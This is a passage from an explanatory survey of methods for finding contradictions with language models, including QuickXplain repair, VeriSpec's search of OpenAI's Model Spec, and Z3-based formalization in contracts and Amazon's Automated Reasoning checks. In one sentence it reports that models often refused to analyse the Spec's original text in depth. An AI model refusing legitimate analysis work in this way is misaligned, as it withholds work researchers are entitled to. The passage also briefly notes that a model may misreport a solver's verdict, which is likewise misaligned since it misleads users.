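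| Model | VitaminC, direct | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, direct | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.4% | 97.5% | 80.5% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7% | 98.3% | 83.3% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.0% | 99.0% | 82.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
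| Mistral Large 2 | 60.3% | 97.8% | 78.0% | 99.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain on VitaminC, where it kept 57% of valid claims when judging directly and 97% with QXR. On FEVER it did slightly better without QXR, with an F1 score of 0.989 against 0.964. No other model did better without QXR on either dataset. All these models now have successors, which may benefit less from QXR.

He and colleagues attribute the low direct scores to over-pruning, in which the model notices a contradiction and deletes far more claims than necessary. This can't fully explain the result for Opus 4.6, because only 65% of the claims it kept on VitaminC were valid. An average VitaminC set has 28 claims and needs four deletions, so about 86% of a random selection would be valid, and something other than poor judgment probably lowered the score. The prompt required the model to copy out every claim it kept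 in a particular format. If a third of its replies had failed to do this and scored zero, the rest would have averaged about 98% valid, with about 86% of valid claims kept. This is speculation, but if it is correct, the real improvement would be much smaller.

The wording of the direct prompt may also matter. According to the paper, the model has to return the largest consistent set, but the printed prompt asks only for claims that are consistent with one another, so a reply with just two compatible claims would satisfy it. Wording isn't the whole explanation, because models still kept only 57% to 91% of valid claims when a different prompt told them to find each contradiction and decide which claim to keep. The alternative prompts were tested on only part of the VitaminC data, and the choice of data made a large difference. With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an F1 score of 0.81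 on that part and 0.91 on the full set.

QXR keeps more valid claims but leaves some contradictions in. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, 93.8% of the claims it kept on VitaminC were valid, which means between one and two of the four planted contradictions remained in an average set. With Opus 4.6, about one remained for every three sets. One reason may be that QXR stops as soon as the judge labels the remaining claims consistent. The judge has to assess about 25 claims at once to decide this, which is the kind of judgment the method is meant to avoid.

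The scores are also easier to achieve than they look. Deleting nothing from VitaminC would keep every valid claim and give an F1 score of about 0.92, higher than six of the seven models achieved directly. QXR scored 0.96 to 0.98.

### Conflicting search results

The researchers also tested QXR on RAMDocs, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Each test had 30 text snippets and ten annotated conflicts, such as two snippets that give incompatible answers to the same question.

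| Model | F1, direct | F1, QXR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.741 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.845 | 0.920 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.724 | 0.863 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.882 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.861 | 0.904 |

All five models kept more valid snippets with QXR, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 this didn't make up for the extra invalid ones it also kept. Qwen2.5 32B kept 99.8% of valid snippets, and about 15% of what it kept was invalid. A judge that missed most conflicts, and so deleted very little, could produce the same figures.

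### Planted pairs and imperfect judges

The VitaminC test doesn't cover the failure that motivates the method, because every contradiction planted in it is between two claims. A reliable pairwise check would find them all. He and colleagues didn't run one, arguing that pairwise checks take a lot of computation and can't guarantee consistency. That is true in general, but a set of 28 claims needs only 378 checks, which is feasible in an experiment, and the comparison would have shown whether QXR's advantage comes from checking claims as sets.

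FEVER is closer to the intended problem because its false claims conflict with evidence that can consist of several sentences. However, the paper doesn't report how many conflicts involve more than two claims. Song and colleagues' harder dataset does contain conflicts among three sentences and would be a better test.

QXR's guarantees also assume a perfect judge, but the judges tested earlier on labelled contradictions were far from perfect. If a judge has an independent 95% chance of answering each query correctly, the chance that all ten answers in the search above are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A single error can change the result. If the judge had wrongly answered "yes" to query 5 and made no other mistakes, the search would have returned claims 3, 4, 5 and 7. Deleting claim 5 would then leave claims 3, 4 and 7 in conflict.

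The method could still work well with an imperfect judge if smaller groups are easier to judge. There is some evidence from formal logic that they are. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often make faulty inferences in long proofs but reject the same inferences when shown them in isolation.

### Detection compared with localization

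The ContraDoc tests showed that a judge can flag a contradictory text without finding the conflict. Finding the conflict is called localization. Over-pruning suggests to He and colleagues that models detect conflicts they can't locate. Song and colleagues measured localization directly by asking GPT-4o which answers in a set were responsible for its contradictions. It listed nearly all of them but also included sound answers, and its list was exactly right in only 73% of cases.

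A detector that lists every sentence in a document is certain to include the conflicting ones, so Tan and colleagues, who study contradictions within documents, also measure what share of the listed sentences belong to the conflict. They point out that a judge must both flag the document and find the conflicting sentences, so the two success rates multiply. If a judge flags 80% of contradictory documents and finds the conflicting sentences in 70% of those, it succeeds on 56% overall. To find more of the sentences, they delete the ones the model has listed from the document and ask again until it reports no contradiction. The model then reviews the combined list and removes sentences that don't belong.

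Model judges can also have the opposite problem, where they look in the right place but cannot tell a faulty text from a sound one. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on medical errors rather than contradictions, using pairs of notes, one with an error and one with the error corrected. On one dataset, the models identified the sentence containing the error in the faulty note 69% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. But they often called the corrected note faulty as well. In 38% of the pairs where a model rejected both notes, it had pointed to the erroneous sentence in one and the corrected version of that sentence in the other.

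### Deleting a true claim

The smallest possible repair can make a set of claims less accurate, even with a perfect judge. Suppose Ana did attend the budget meeting. Then at least one of claims 3 and 7 is false, and so is at least one of claims 5 and 8. The smallest repair deletes the true claim that she attended and keeps at least two false ones.

The scores on VitaminC wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake, because when several repairs are equally small, He and colleagues compare the method's output with whichever repair it matches best. A method that always deleted the true claim from a conflicting pair and kept the false one would therefore get a perfect score. They warn that automatic deletion could suppress a minority view that happens to be right. Some apparent conflicts are only differences in how much detail two sources give.

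They suggest giving each claim a weight, so that the method is more likely to delete claims from less reliable sources. In the example, a trusted attendance list could give claim 4 a high weight, and the repair that deletes the least total weight might then remove claims 7 and 8 instead. But this requires good estimates of reliability. BeliefBank also used weights, and its solver still marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

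## Searching the OpenAI Model Spec for conflicting rules

Rules can conflict in the same way as claims. Suppose a user gives ChatGPT a short program that doesn't run because a bracket is missing. The user asks it to add explanatory comments and wants only the code back. One rule in OpenAI's Model Spec is that a model transforming a text shouldn't change anything the user didn't ask it to change. Another is that code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. The model breaks the first rule if it adds the bracket and the second if it doesn't.

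Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, found this conflict with VeriSpec, their method for searching a rulebook with a language model. Rules aren't claims, but we can restate these two as claims about the reply and add a fact about the situation:

- The reply changes nothing in the program except for adding comments.
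- The program in the reply runs.
- The user's program doesn't run.

Like the claims about the train, these three conflict only when taken together, so someone who reads only the two rules may see nothing wrong.

### Why conflicts in the Spec matter

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company uses the Spec to train and evaluate its models and aims to make the Spec's rules "fully consistent with one another". Developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them.

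A judge can't make up for a conflict in the rules it applies. If it flags every reply that breaks a rule, it will flag both the repaired program and the unrepaired one. If it has to pick the better of the two, its choice will depend on which rule it gives more weight. Developers might then blame the judge, especially since Liao and colleagues found that judges apply the Spec's rules unevenly even when there is no conflict.

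Other researchers have looked for conflicts by giving models difficult scenarios and noting where the models disagree. Xie and colleagues point out that disagreement may only reflect differences in training, and that a real conflict stays hidden if all the models resolve it the same way. VeriSpec avoids both problems by checking the text of the Spec itself.

### What counts as a conflict

Each section of the Spec has one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. When rules at different levels conflict, the higher-level rule takes precedence. In the October 2025 version, users and developers can also override user-level rules with explicit instructions, and they can override guidelines implicitly (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

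Because the levels already settle many conflicts, Xie and colleagues look only for conflicts between rules at the same level. They divide each rule into a precondition *P*, which describes when it applies, and a postcondition *Q*, which describes what the model must then do. Two rules at the same level conflict if there is a possible situation *s* in which

*P*₁(*s*) and *P*₂(*s*) both hold, but no behaviour satisfies both *Q*₁(*s*) and *Q*₂(*s*)

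This must still be true given the context of both rules, including any examples, exceptions and advice on trade-offs elsewhere in the Spec.

A single situation, called a witness, is enough to show that both rules can apply at once. The claim that no behaviour satisfies both is harder to prove, but easy to refute with one reply that follows both rules.

The definition covers only two rules at a time, so VeriSpec can't report a conflict that arises only among three or more rules, like the one in the loop of five claims about the committee.

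### From 405 rules to 32 units

The Spec already contained 279 short codes that seem to mark individual rules. Xie and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, add codes to the rules that lacked them, which brought the total to 405. A sentence counts as a rule if it requires, recommends, forbids or permits some behaviour. "The assistant may refuse" is a rule, but "the assistant may encounter errors" isn't. Xie and colleagues also replaced the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones, because models often refused to analyse the original text in depth.

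The 405 rules form 405 × 404 / 2 = 81,810 pairs, of which 27,589 are at the same level. To avoid checking every pair, the researchers used agents to sort the rules into 45 topics, such as when to decline a request. They then put rules with the same topic and level together, which gave 113 groups. Many groups had only one or two rules, so the researchers merged small groups with related ones until they had 32 units of 5 to 26 rules each.

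The search compares rules only within a unit. A unit of 26 rules contains 325 pairs, so 32 units can contain at most 10,400 pairs. At least 62% of the same-level pairs were therefore never in the same unit. Most of those pairs presumably concern unrelated behaviour, but rules on different topics can conflict. The two rules about code had different topics, and the search apparently found their conflict only because merging had put them in the same unit.

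### The burden of proof

Claude Opus 5 read each unit five times, along with the context of its rules. To report a conflict, it had to do three things:

1. Describe a concrete situation and explain why both rules apply to it.
2. Argue that no reply could satisfy both rules.
3. Argue that the context doesn't resolve the conflict.

This produced 17 reports, or 13 after the researchers merged those describing the same conflict. Two reviewers independently checked each one, discussed any disagreements, and accepted five.

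Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods, all using the same model and five attempts.

| Method | What the model read | Proof required | Reports | Valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Whole Spec | No | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Direct prompt | Whole Spec | No | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Section text | One section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Section rules | Extracted rules, grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
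| Plain detection | Extracted rules, in the 32 units | No | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | Extracted rules, in the 32 units | Yes | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Comparing plain detection with VeriSpec is most informative because both used the same model, units and context. Requiring a proof cut false reports by 96%, from 218 to 8. Precision, the share of reports that are valid, rose from 1.4% to 38.5%. Both precision figures are uncertain because there were so few valid reports, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.5% to 4% for plain detection and 18% to 64% for VeriSpec. But the intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

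VeriSpec found five valid conflicts and plain detection found three, a difference that could easily be chance. Xie and colleagues don't report whether the five include the three, so the stricter prompt may have missed some valid conflicts that plain detection found.

In most of plain detection's false reports, the model overlooked an exception, an example, a difference in authority, or a reply that would satisfy both rules. A model that has to argue that nothing resolves the conflict is more likely to look for these. The experiment doesn't show which part of the proof helped most, because VeriSpec required all the parts together.

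The human time saved probably matters more than the cost of the model. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each report, checking plain detection's 221 reports takes about 55 hours, or 18 hours per valid conflict. Checking VeriSpec's 13 reports takes a little over three hours, or 39 minutes per valid conflict.

The two methods that read the whole Spec often missed exceptions close to the rules they reported. One reported a conflict between the permission to transform a user's text and the bans on certain content, although the passage granting the permission explicitly covers such content. The methods that worked by section couldn't compare rules from different sections, and each found only a conflict about legal omissions, whose two rules are in the same section. These methods required proof of each conflict and the whole-Spec methods didn't, so a whole-Spec search that also required proof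 might do better.

### Can a reader reconcile the rules?

All five accepted conflicts are at the system or user level, although 190 of the 405 rules are at the root level. One reason may be that OpenAI already has a tie-breaker for root rules. In the October 2025 version, the model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict.

Under the Model Spec, the model should obey local law and tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. These rules would conflict if a country required an omission and forbade any mention of it. In the October 2025 wording, however, the model should follow local law in a way "consistent with our Red-line principles", and for ChatGPT those principles include openness about changes made for legal reasons. A reader could conclude that ChatGPT should put disclosure ahead of local law. OpenAI doesn't require other companies that build on its models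 to follow that principle, so the conflict could remain in their products.

Under the Model Spec, the model should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong when asked about them. In roleplay and creative work, it should comply without imposing an objective point of view. Xie and colleagues' example of a conflict between these rules is a request for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. But this request isn't really a question about slavery, so arguably only the rule on creative work applies.

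**Output-only tasks.** A developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a program to read, with nothing added. Under one rule, the model should translate without comment, and under another, it should point out false premises in a request. The sentence is false, but the model can still translate it correctly, so the request doesn't depend on a false premise. The developer's explicit instruction would also override a user-level rule about premises. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the version of the spec that Xie and colleagues tested, released on August 18, 2026, had just clarified how models should handle false premises, so the apparent conflict may have come from a recent edit.

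**Sycophantic reassurance.** A mother describes putting her child at risk and then writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." Under one rule, the model may be polite to avoid worsening someone's worries about their self-image. Under another, it shouldn't flatter users. But "may" only gives permission, so a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, and the case doesn't meet Xie and colleagues' definition of a conflict. They kept the rules in ordinary English partly because formalization can lose the difference between "may" and "must", but they seem to have overlooked that difference here. OpenAI had also described how the Spec handles a similar tension: politeness should stop short of white lies that amount to sycophancy.

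**Broken code.** The word "typically" in the rule about working code leaves room for exceptions. The model could follow the rule against unrequested changes by leaving the bracket out and adding a comment on that line warning that the program won't run. But the rules don't establish that this is one of the exceptions, and another reader could just as reasonably want the bracket fixed.

The conflicts over broken code and legal omissions therefore seem the strongest. If only those two count, VeriSpec's precision falls to 2 in 13, or about 15%. Some of plain detection's three valid reports might also fail the same scrutiny, so the benefit of requiring proof could still be large.

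Xie and colleagues validated the reports themselves, and they don't say how often their two reviewers agreed before discussing the cases. Outside reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each report would provide better evidence. OpenAI responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them internally, but that doesn't confirm that the rules conflict.

### Conflicts the search may have missed

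Precision doesn't measure recall, the share of real conflicts that a method finds. VeriSpec's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many conflicts the Spec contains.

Xie and colleagues report that the number of distinct candidates levelled off by the fifth run, but the small number of repeats suggests that the search wasn't finished. If the 17 reports include every repeat, at least nine of the 13 candidates appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is a standard way to judge how much a sample has missed. By this estimate, the chance that the next report is new is roughly the share of reports that have appeared only once, which here is at least 9/17, or 53%. The five runs averaged 3.4 reports each, so a sixth would probably have produced about two new candidates, though not all would have been valid.

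Running the search more times wouldn't find conflicts between rules in different units. To estimate recall, researchers could plant known conflicts in a copy of the Spec and count how many the search finds. This estimate would be too high if planted conflicts are easier to find than natural ones.

The tested version of the Spec is already out of date. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on October 29, 2026. OpenAI also dropped most of the style rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). These changes may have removed some of the five conflicts or introduced new ones.

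Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the levels of authority were essentially unchanged but that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from root to user level. The rule used to override any user-level rule it conflicted with, but the levels no longer settle those conflicts. A VeriSpec search costs about $56, so OpenAI could afford to run one after every revision, but someone would still have to check the reports.

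## Translating text into logic and running a solver

VeriSpec leaves the Model Spec's rules in English, so a language model still decides whether two of them conflict. The alternative is to translate the text into formulas and let a solver decide. A checker of this kind works in four steps:

1. A language model picks out the claims in a text.
2. The model translates each claim into a formula. This step is formalization.
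3. A solver, such as the widely used Z3, looks for a situation in which all the formulas are true.
4. If there is none, the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and can list formulas that conflict. The checker then shows the user the matching claims.

Z3 can handle numbers as well as true-or-false statements. For the traveller's train, let *t* be the hour of arrival. The three claims become "*t* = 8 or *t* = 9", "*t* ≠ 8" and "*t* ≠ 9". No value of *t* satisfies all three, so Z3 returns "unsat". It checks the claims together, so it finds the contradiction even though every pair is consistent. Checking consistency is NP-hard in general, but the formulas from an ordinary text are usually simple enough to check quickly.

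The solver's list may include formulas that the conflict doesn't need. QuickXplain can reduce the list to a minimal conflicting set. Using a solver to answer QuickXplain's queries avoids the mistakes that a language model can make, which can mislead the search.

### Filing jointly and separately

The tax case about Alice and Bob is harder. Let *J* stand for "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" and *S* for "Alice and Bob file separately in 2017". If we give the solver only *J* and *S*, it returns "sat", meaning that both can be true, because no formula relates the two letters.

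A human reader knows that no couple does both in the same year. The solver needs this as a third formula:

not (*J* and *S*)

The solver now returns "unsat". The conflict comes from two claims in the text and an unstated rule, so a good report should also show the rule, in case the user disagrees with it.

We could avoid the extra rule by translating "file separately" as "not *J*". The solver would then find the conflict, but a couple that filed no return would count as filing separately. The two claims are contraries, and this translation treats them as contradictories.

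A better option is a single variable, filing status, that takes one value from a fixed list. The AWS documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends such lists for mutually exclusive categories but warns against them for categories that can overlap. If a customer's type must be either "veteran" or "teacher", a veteran who teaches would produce a contradiction.

A wrong background rule causes false alarms in the same way. For example, if a translator added the rule "every child is a dependent", the solver would report a contradiction in the tax cases where someone has a child but no dependents. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* lists implicit background knowledge among the main challenges of translating text into logic.

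### What the solver guarantees

If the solver works correctly, "unsat" means that no situation makes all the formulas true. The formulas may still misstate the text, because the translation can omit a rule and hide a real contradiction, or invent a rule and create a false contradiction.

*Position* (2026) argues that better automatic translation won't make solvers unnecessary, because a language model acting as the final check will sometimes accept wrong answers. This seems right, but it applies only to the final check. One of the paper's examples is a system that proves mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. People had already written those theorems as formulas. A checker for ordinary text has to produce its own formulas, and the solver can't check whether they match the text.

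A language model that is supposed to run a solver can also misreport the verdict, so a checker should read the verdict directly from the solver's output.

### Contracts judged by models and by Z3

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, compared models with Z3 on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each test pairs a clause *P* with a statement *H*, and Z3 can classify the pair with two checks:

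- If "*P* and not *H*" is impossible, the clause entails the statement.
- If "*P* and *H*" is impossible, the clause contradicts the statement.
- If both are possible, the pair is neutral.

If both are impossible, *P* contradicts itself, which usually means that the translation is wrong. The researchers treated such output as invalid.

The experiment tested each model in four conditions. In the first, the model received the guidelines that human annotators had used and chose a label. In the second, it received the much longer formalization prompt but still chose a label directly. In the third, it wrote formulas and then gave its own verdict on them. In the fourth, Z3 gave the verdict on the formulas.

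| Model | Guidelines | Formalization prompt | Formulas, model's verdict | Formulas, Z3's verdict | Invalid output for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

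Calling every pair neutral would have scored 48%. Three of the five models did best when they wrote formulas and judged them without Z3, and the other two did best with the guidelines alone.

Z3's verdicts were less accurate than the models' own verdicts on the formulas, partly because some of the programs the models wrote for Z3 didn't run. The models had three attempts to fix errors, and invalid output seems to count as wrong. Excluding invalid output would raise DeepSeek's score from 45% to about 59%.

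Claude's figures are also unclear. Claude produced no invalid output, and the errors in Wang and colleagues' breakdown by type for Z3's verdicts add up to only 12% of cases. The accuracy of those verdicts would then be 88% instead of 74.5%, and would exceed Claude's own 83%.

For all five models, Z3 missed more contradictions than the model itself did when following the guidelines. It labelled contradictions as neutral in 2–7% of all cases, compared with 0.5–4% for the models. But it also raised fewer false alarms, labelling neutral pairs as contradictions in at most 4% of cases, compared with 4–11%. We would expect both differences if the formulas often lack background rules, because the solver then finds too few conflicts.

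### Where the translations failed

Many inferences that a lawyer would accept depend on something the contract doesn't state. For example, one clause limits the use of confidential information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This forbids using the information for purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, so the researchers labelled the relation between the two statements neutral. When they relabelled an existing dataset by this strict standard, they changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral.

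The standard for entailment can be too strict. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Wang and colleagues say this doesn't entail that confidential information may include spoken information, because treating speech as a form of disclosure requires an extra assumption. Many readers would disagree. Their two annotators gave the same label in 81% of cases, and most of their disagreements were about whether a pair was entailed or neutral. Some of the answers counted as Z3's errors may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the clause.

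The models also invented rules. For a clause requiring each party to return materials on request, one formalization added permissions and obligations that the clause didn't mention and that would continue after the agreement ended. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking models to write down the assumptions behind a contract. The solver needs rules that models would leave out without this request, but the request may also lead them to add false ones.

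### Checking the steps of an argument

Solvers can also check a model's reasoning step by step. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for people who read long reasoning traces. ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and asks a language model which earlier sentences each one relies on. Another model translates each sentence and its premises into formulas, and Z3 checks whether the sentence follows from them.

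In one example, a model has to calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Its output gives the launch year as 1992 and computes 2025 − 1992. The subtraction follows from that premise, so the logical check should accept it, but Hubble was launched in 1990. ReasonDiag checks facts separately by searching the web for evidence.

The logical check depends on finding the right premises. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models found 90% of them. If a necessary premise is missing, a sound step will look like a mistake, so the tool presents its results as suggestions and lets the user inspect the evidence. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) also formalizes each step and identifies the premises it relies on.

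### Moral answers in modal logic

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, used formalization to test whether models contradict themselves on moral questions. They wrote four scenarios and asked about each one from the viewpoint of three ethical theories, with three wordings per theory. Three small models answered all 36 prompts. Agents based on Google's Gemini models worked with human annotators to translate the answers into modal logic, which adds symbols for "necessarily", "possibly" and "it is obligatory that". For each set of three wordings, the researchers then compared each model's three answers in pairs.

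The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from 7 of 9 pairs in one scenario, where someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. The full results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even some of these conflicts are doubtful. In the grocery-store scenario, one of Llama's answers was that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. Another was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. The researchers translated these as

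*M* ↔ *B* and *M* ↔ O(*W* and *E*)

where *M* is the correctness of the choice, *B* is that motivations and consequences form its basis, and O means "it is obligatory that". It follows that *B* ↔ O(*W* and *E*). Nokhiz and colleagues count the answers as conflicting because the two sides of this formula don't mean the same thing. But claims with different meanings can both be true. All 11 formulas for the two answers hold if the mother is told the lie and not the truth, the lie isn't a straightforward violation of the duty to be truthful, and every other basic statement is true. A solver would have returned "sat", but the researchers seem to have compared the formulas without one.

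Another problem is that the translation uses the same symbol, *M*, for two different questions. One prompt asks whether lying to the mother is correct, and the other asks whether telling her the truth is.

In a scenario about library budgets, Llama wrote that sharing money among smaller branches was "morally correct", and the translation turned this into an obligation. In another answer, it wrote that favouring busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable" from a utilitarian perspective. An obligation to share the money would rule out permission to favour busy branches, but neither answer said that an option was required, and both options can be morally acceptable. The models may well be inconsistent about ethics, but these examples are weak evidence for it.

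### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's rules. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025), AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow those rules. In its documentation, however, AWS says that the translation step uses language models and "may contain errors", and that the solver's step is sound if the translation is right.

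A customer first uploads a document such as a staff handbook. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the system turns it into a policy, meaning a set of variables and formal rules. Language models translate the document piece by piece, and the system combines the pieces. A typical rule is

if *isFullTime* and *tenureMonths* > 12, then *eligibleForParentalLeave*

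Different pieces of text may use different names for the same thing, so the system merges variables whose descriptions have similar embeddings. This could wrongly merge opposites, since they can also have similar embeddings.

Customers can then review the policy. The system displays the rules in a fixed form of English, links each one to the sentences it came from, and warns about rules that contradict each other. Customers can also write test questions with known answers.

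To check a chatbot's answer, three language models each translate the conversation into premises and claims. If a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave and the chatbot says yes, the premises are *isFullTime* and *tenureMonths* = 18, and the claim is *eligibleForParentalLeave*. A solver compares the three translations. By default, the system accepts a translation only if all three models agree on its meaning. The main results are:

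| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the claim |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules, or the rules conflict |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree |

If a user writes that they are both full-time and part-time, the result is "Impossible". As with joint and separate filing, the solver can find this conflict only if the policy rules out being both.

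In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it isn't. The low-season fee is $37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the price is

($37.50 × 0.6 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75

This is 35 cents over the budget, but the chatbot is still wrong, because visitors can pay part of the fee with credits that cost $0.60 per dollar of value. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, so the fee is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The visitor can buy $15 of credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $32.125 × 1.1, or about $35.34, within the budget. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

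### What the 99% figure measures

When it launched the service, AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". The research paper reports a similar figure, 99.4%, for what An and colleagues call soundness. They define it as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. On a test with 1,689 statements, the system wrongly approved 10, so its soundness was

1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%

Soundness differs from accuracy, since even a system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. This system approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid statements, or 15%, and its accuracy was 42%.

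The system approved 179 statements, 10 of which were invalid, so someone relying on its approvals would be misled about once in every 18.

| Method | Valid statements approved (of 1,131) | Invalid statements approved (of 558) | Approvals that were right | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's system, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
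| Amazon's system, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 92.0% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% | 97.1% |

With extended thinking, the judge approved nearly four times as many valid statements as Amazon's system, and its approvals were almost as reliable (92.7% versus 94.4%). That difference could be due to chance. The judge has lower soundness mainly because it approves more statements and so has more chances to approve a wrong one.

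The default setting withheld approval from 85% of valid statements and 89% of all statements. These figures count every result except "valid", including wrong verdicts and cases where the system declined to decide because the translations disagreed. An and colleagues accept a low approval rate because they designed the system for uses where a wrong approval has serious consequences. A company that had a person review every unapproved answer would still need human review for most answers.

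The solver gives the customer the rules that support an approval and, for a "satisfiable" result, one case where the claim is true and another where it is false. But an approval covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if no variable records whether the note is fake.

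### "May", "should" and exceptions

Critics of formalization argue that translating ordinary language into formulas loses meaning. For example, "Ana may work from home on Fridays" and "Ana works in the office on Fridays" are consistent. But if *H* stands for "Ana works from home on Fridays", a translator that drops the "may" turns the sentences into *H* and "not *H*", and the solver reports a contradiction. The sentences would also be consistent with "should" in place of "may", since people don't always do what they should.

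Deontic logic, a kind of modal logic for duties and permissions, can distinguish these. In its standard form, "*H* is permitted" means the same as "it is not obligatory that not *H*". Ana's permission to work from home therefore conflicts with a duty not to work from home, but is consistent with her choosing to come in. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to distinguish "may" from "shall", but they acknowledge that their formulas lose some of these distinctions and suggest deontic logic as an improvement.

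Rules with exceptions are harder to translate. If we leave "typically" out of the Model Spec's rule that code should "typically" run, the rule conflicts with the one against unrequested changes. If we add an exception for programs that were already broken, the conflict disappears. The solver would be right about both versions, but it can't determine whether the exception exists. An and colleagues mention Catala, a programming language for legislation in which a general rule can give way to stated exceptions, but someone still has to decide what the exceptions are.

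One reply to these objections is to compare several translations. In Amazon's test, requiring translations from three models to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals almost in half. Comparing translations can't catch a mistake that all three models make, or one in the policy itself. Disagreement also doesn't always mean a translation is wrong. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which describes a tool for building formal arguments, notes that two runs may translate the same request differently, for example when one reuses an existing statement and the other adds a new one. The tool's second model call warns the user about possible mismatches but doesn't block the translation.

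*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a stricter check. It works out possible readings of a sentence from its grammar and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them. If the result is inconclusive, it abstains. This could catch a dropped "not", but a certified translation of an ambiguous sentence may still have the wrong reading. The certificate's reliability also depends on the quality of the list of readings.

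People can also check the translation. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to test whether the diagnoses in an AI-written radiology report follow from the report's own findings. The medical rules that connect findings to diagnoses come from a knowledge base that clinicians have audited. This works best where the same rules apply to thousands of reports, because one audit then covers all of them.

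For contracts, Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the earlier example, the lawyer would only have to say whether the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. The researchers haven't tested this, but it would use the solver to find the missing rule instead of relying on a model to supply it.

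### Logics that tolerate contradictions

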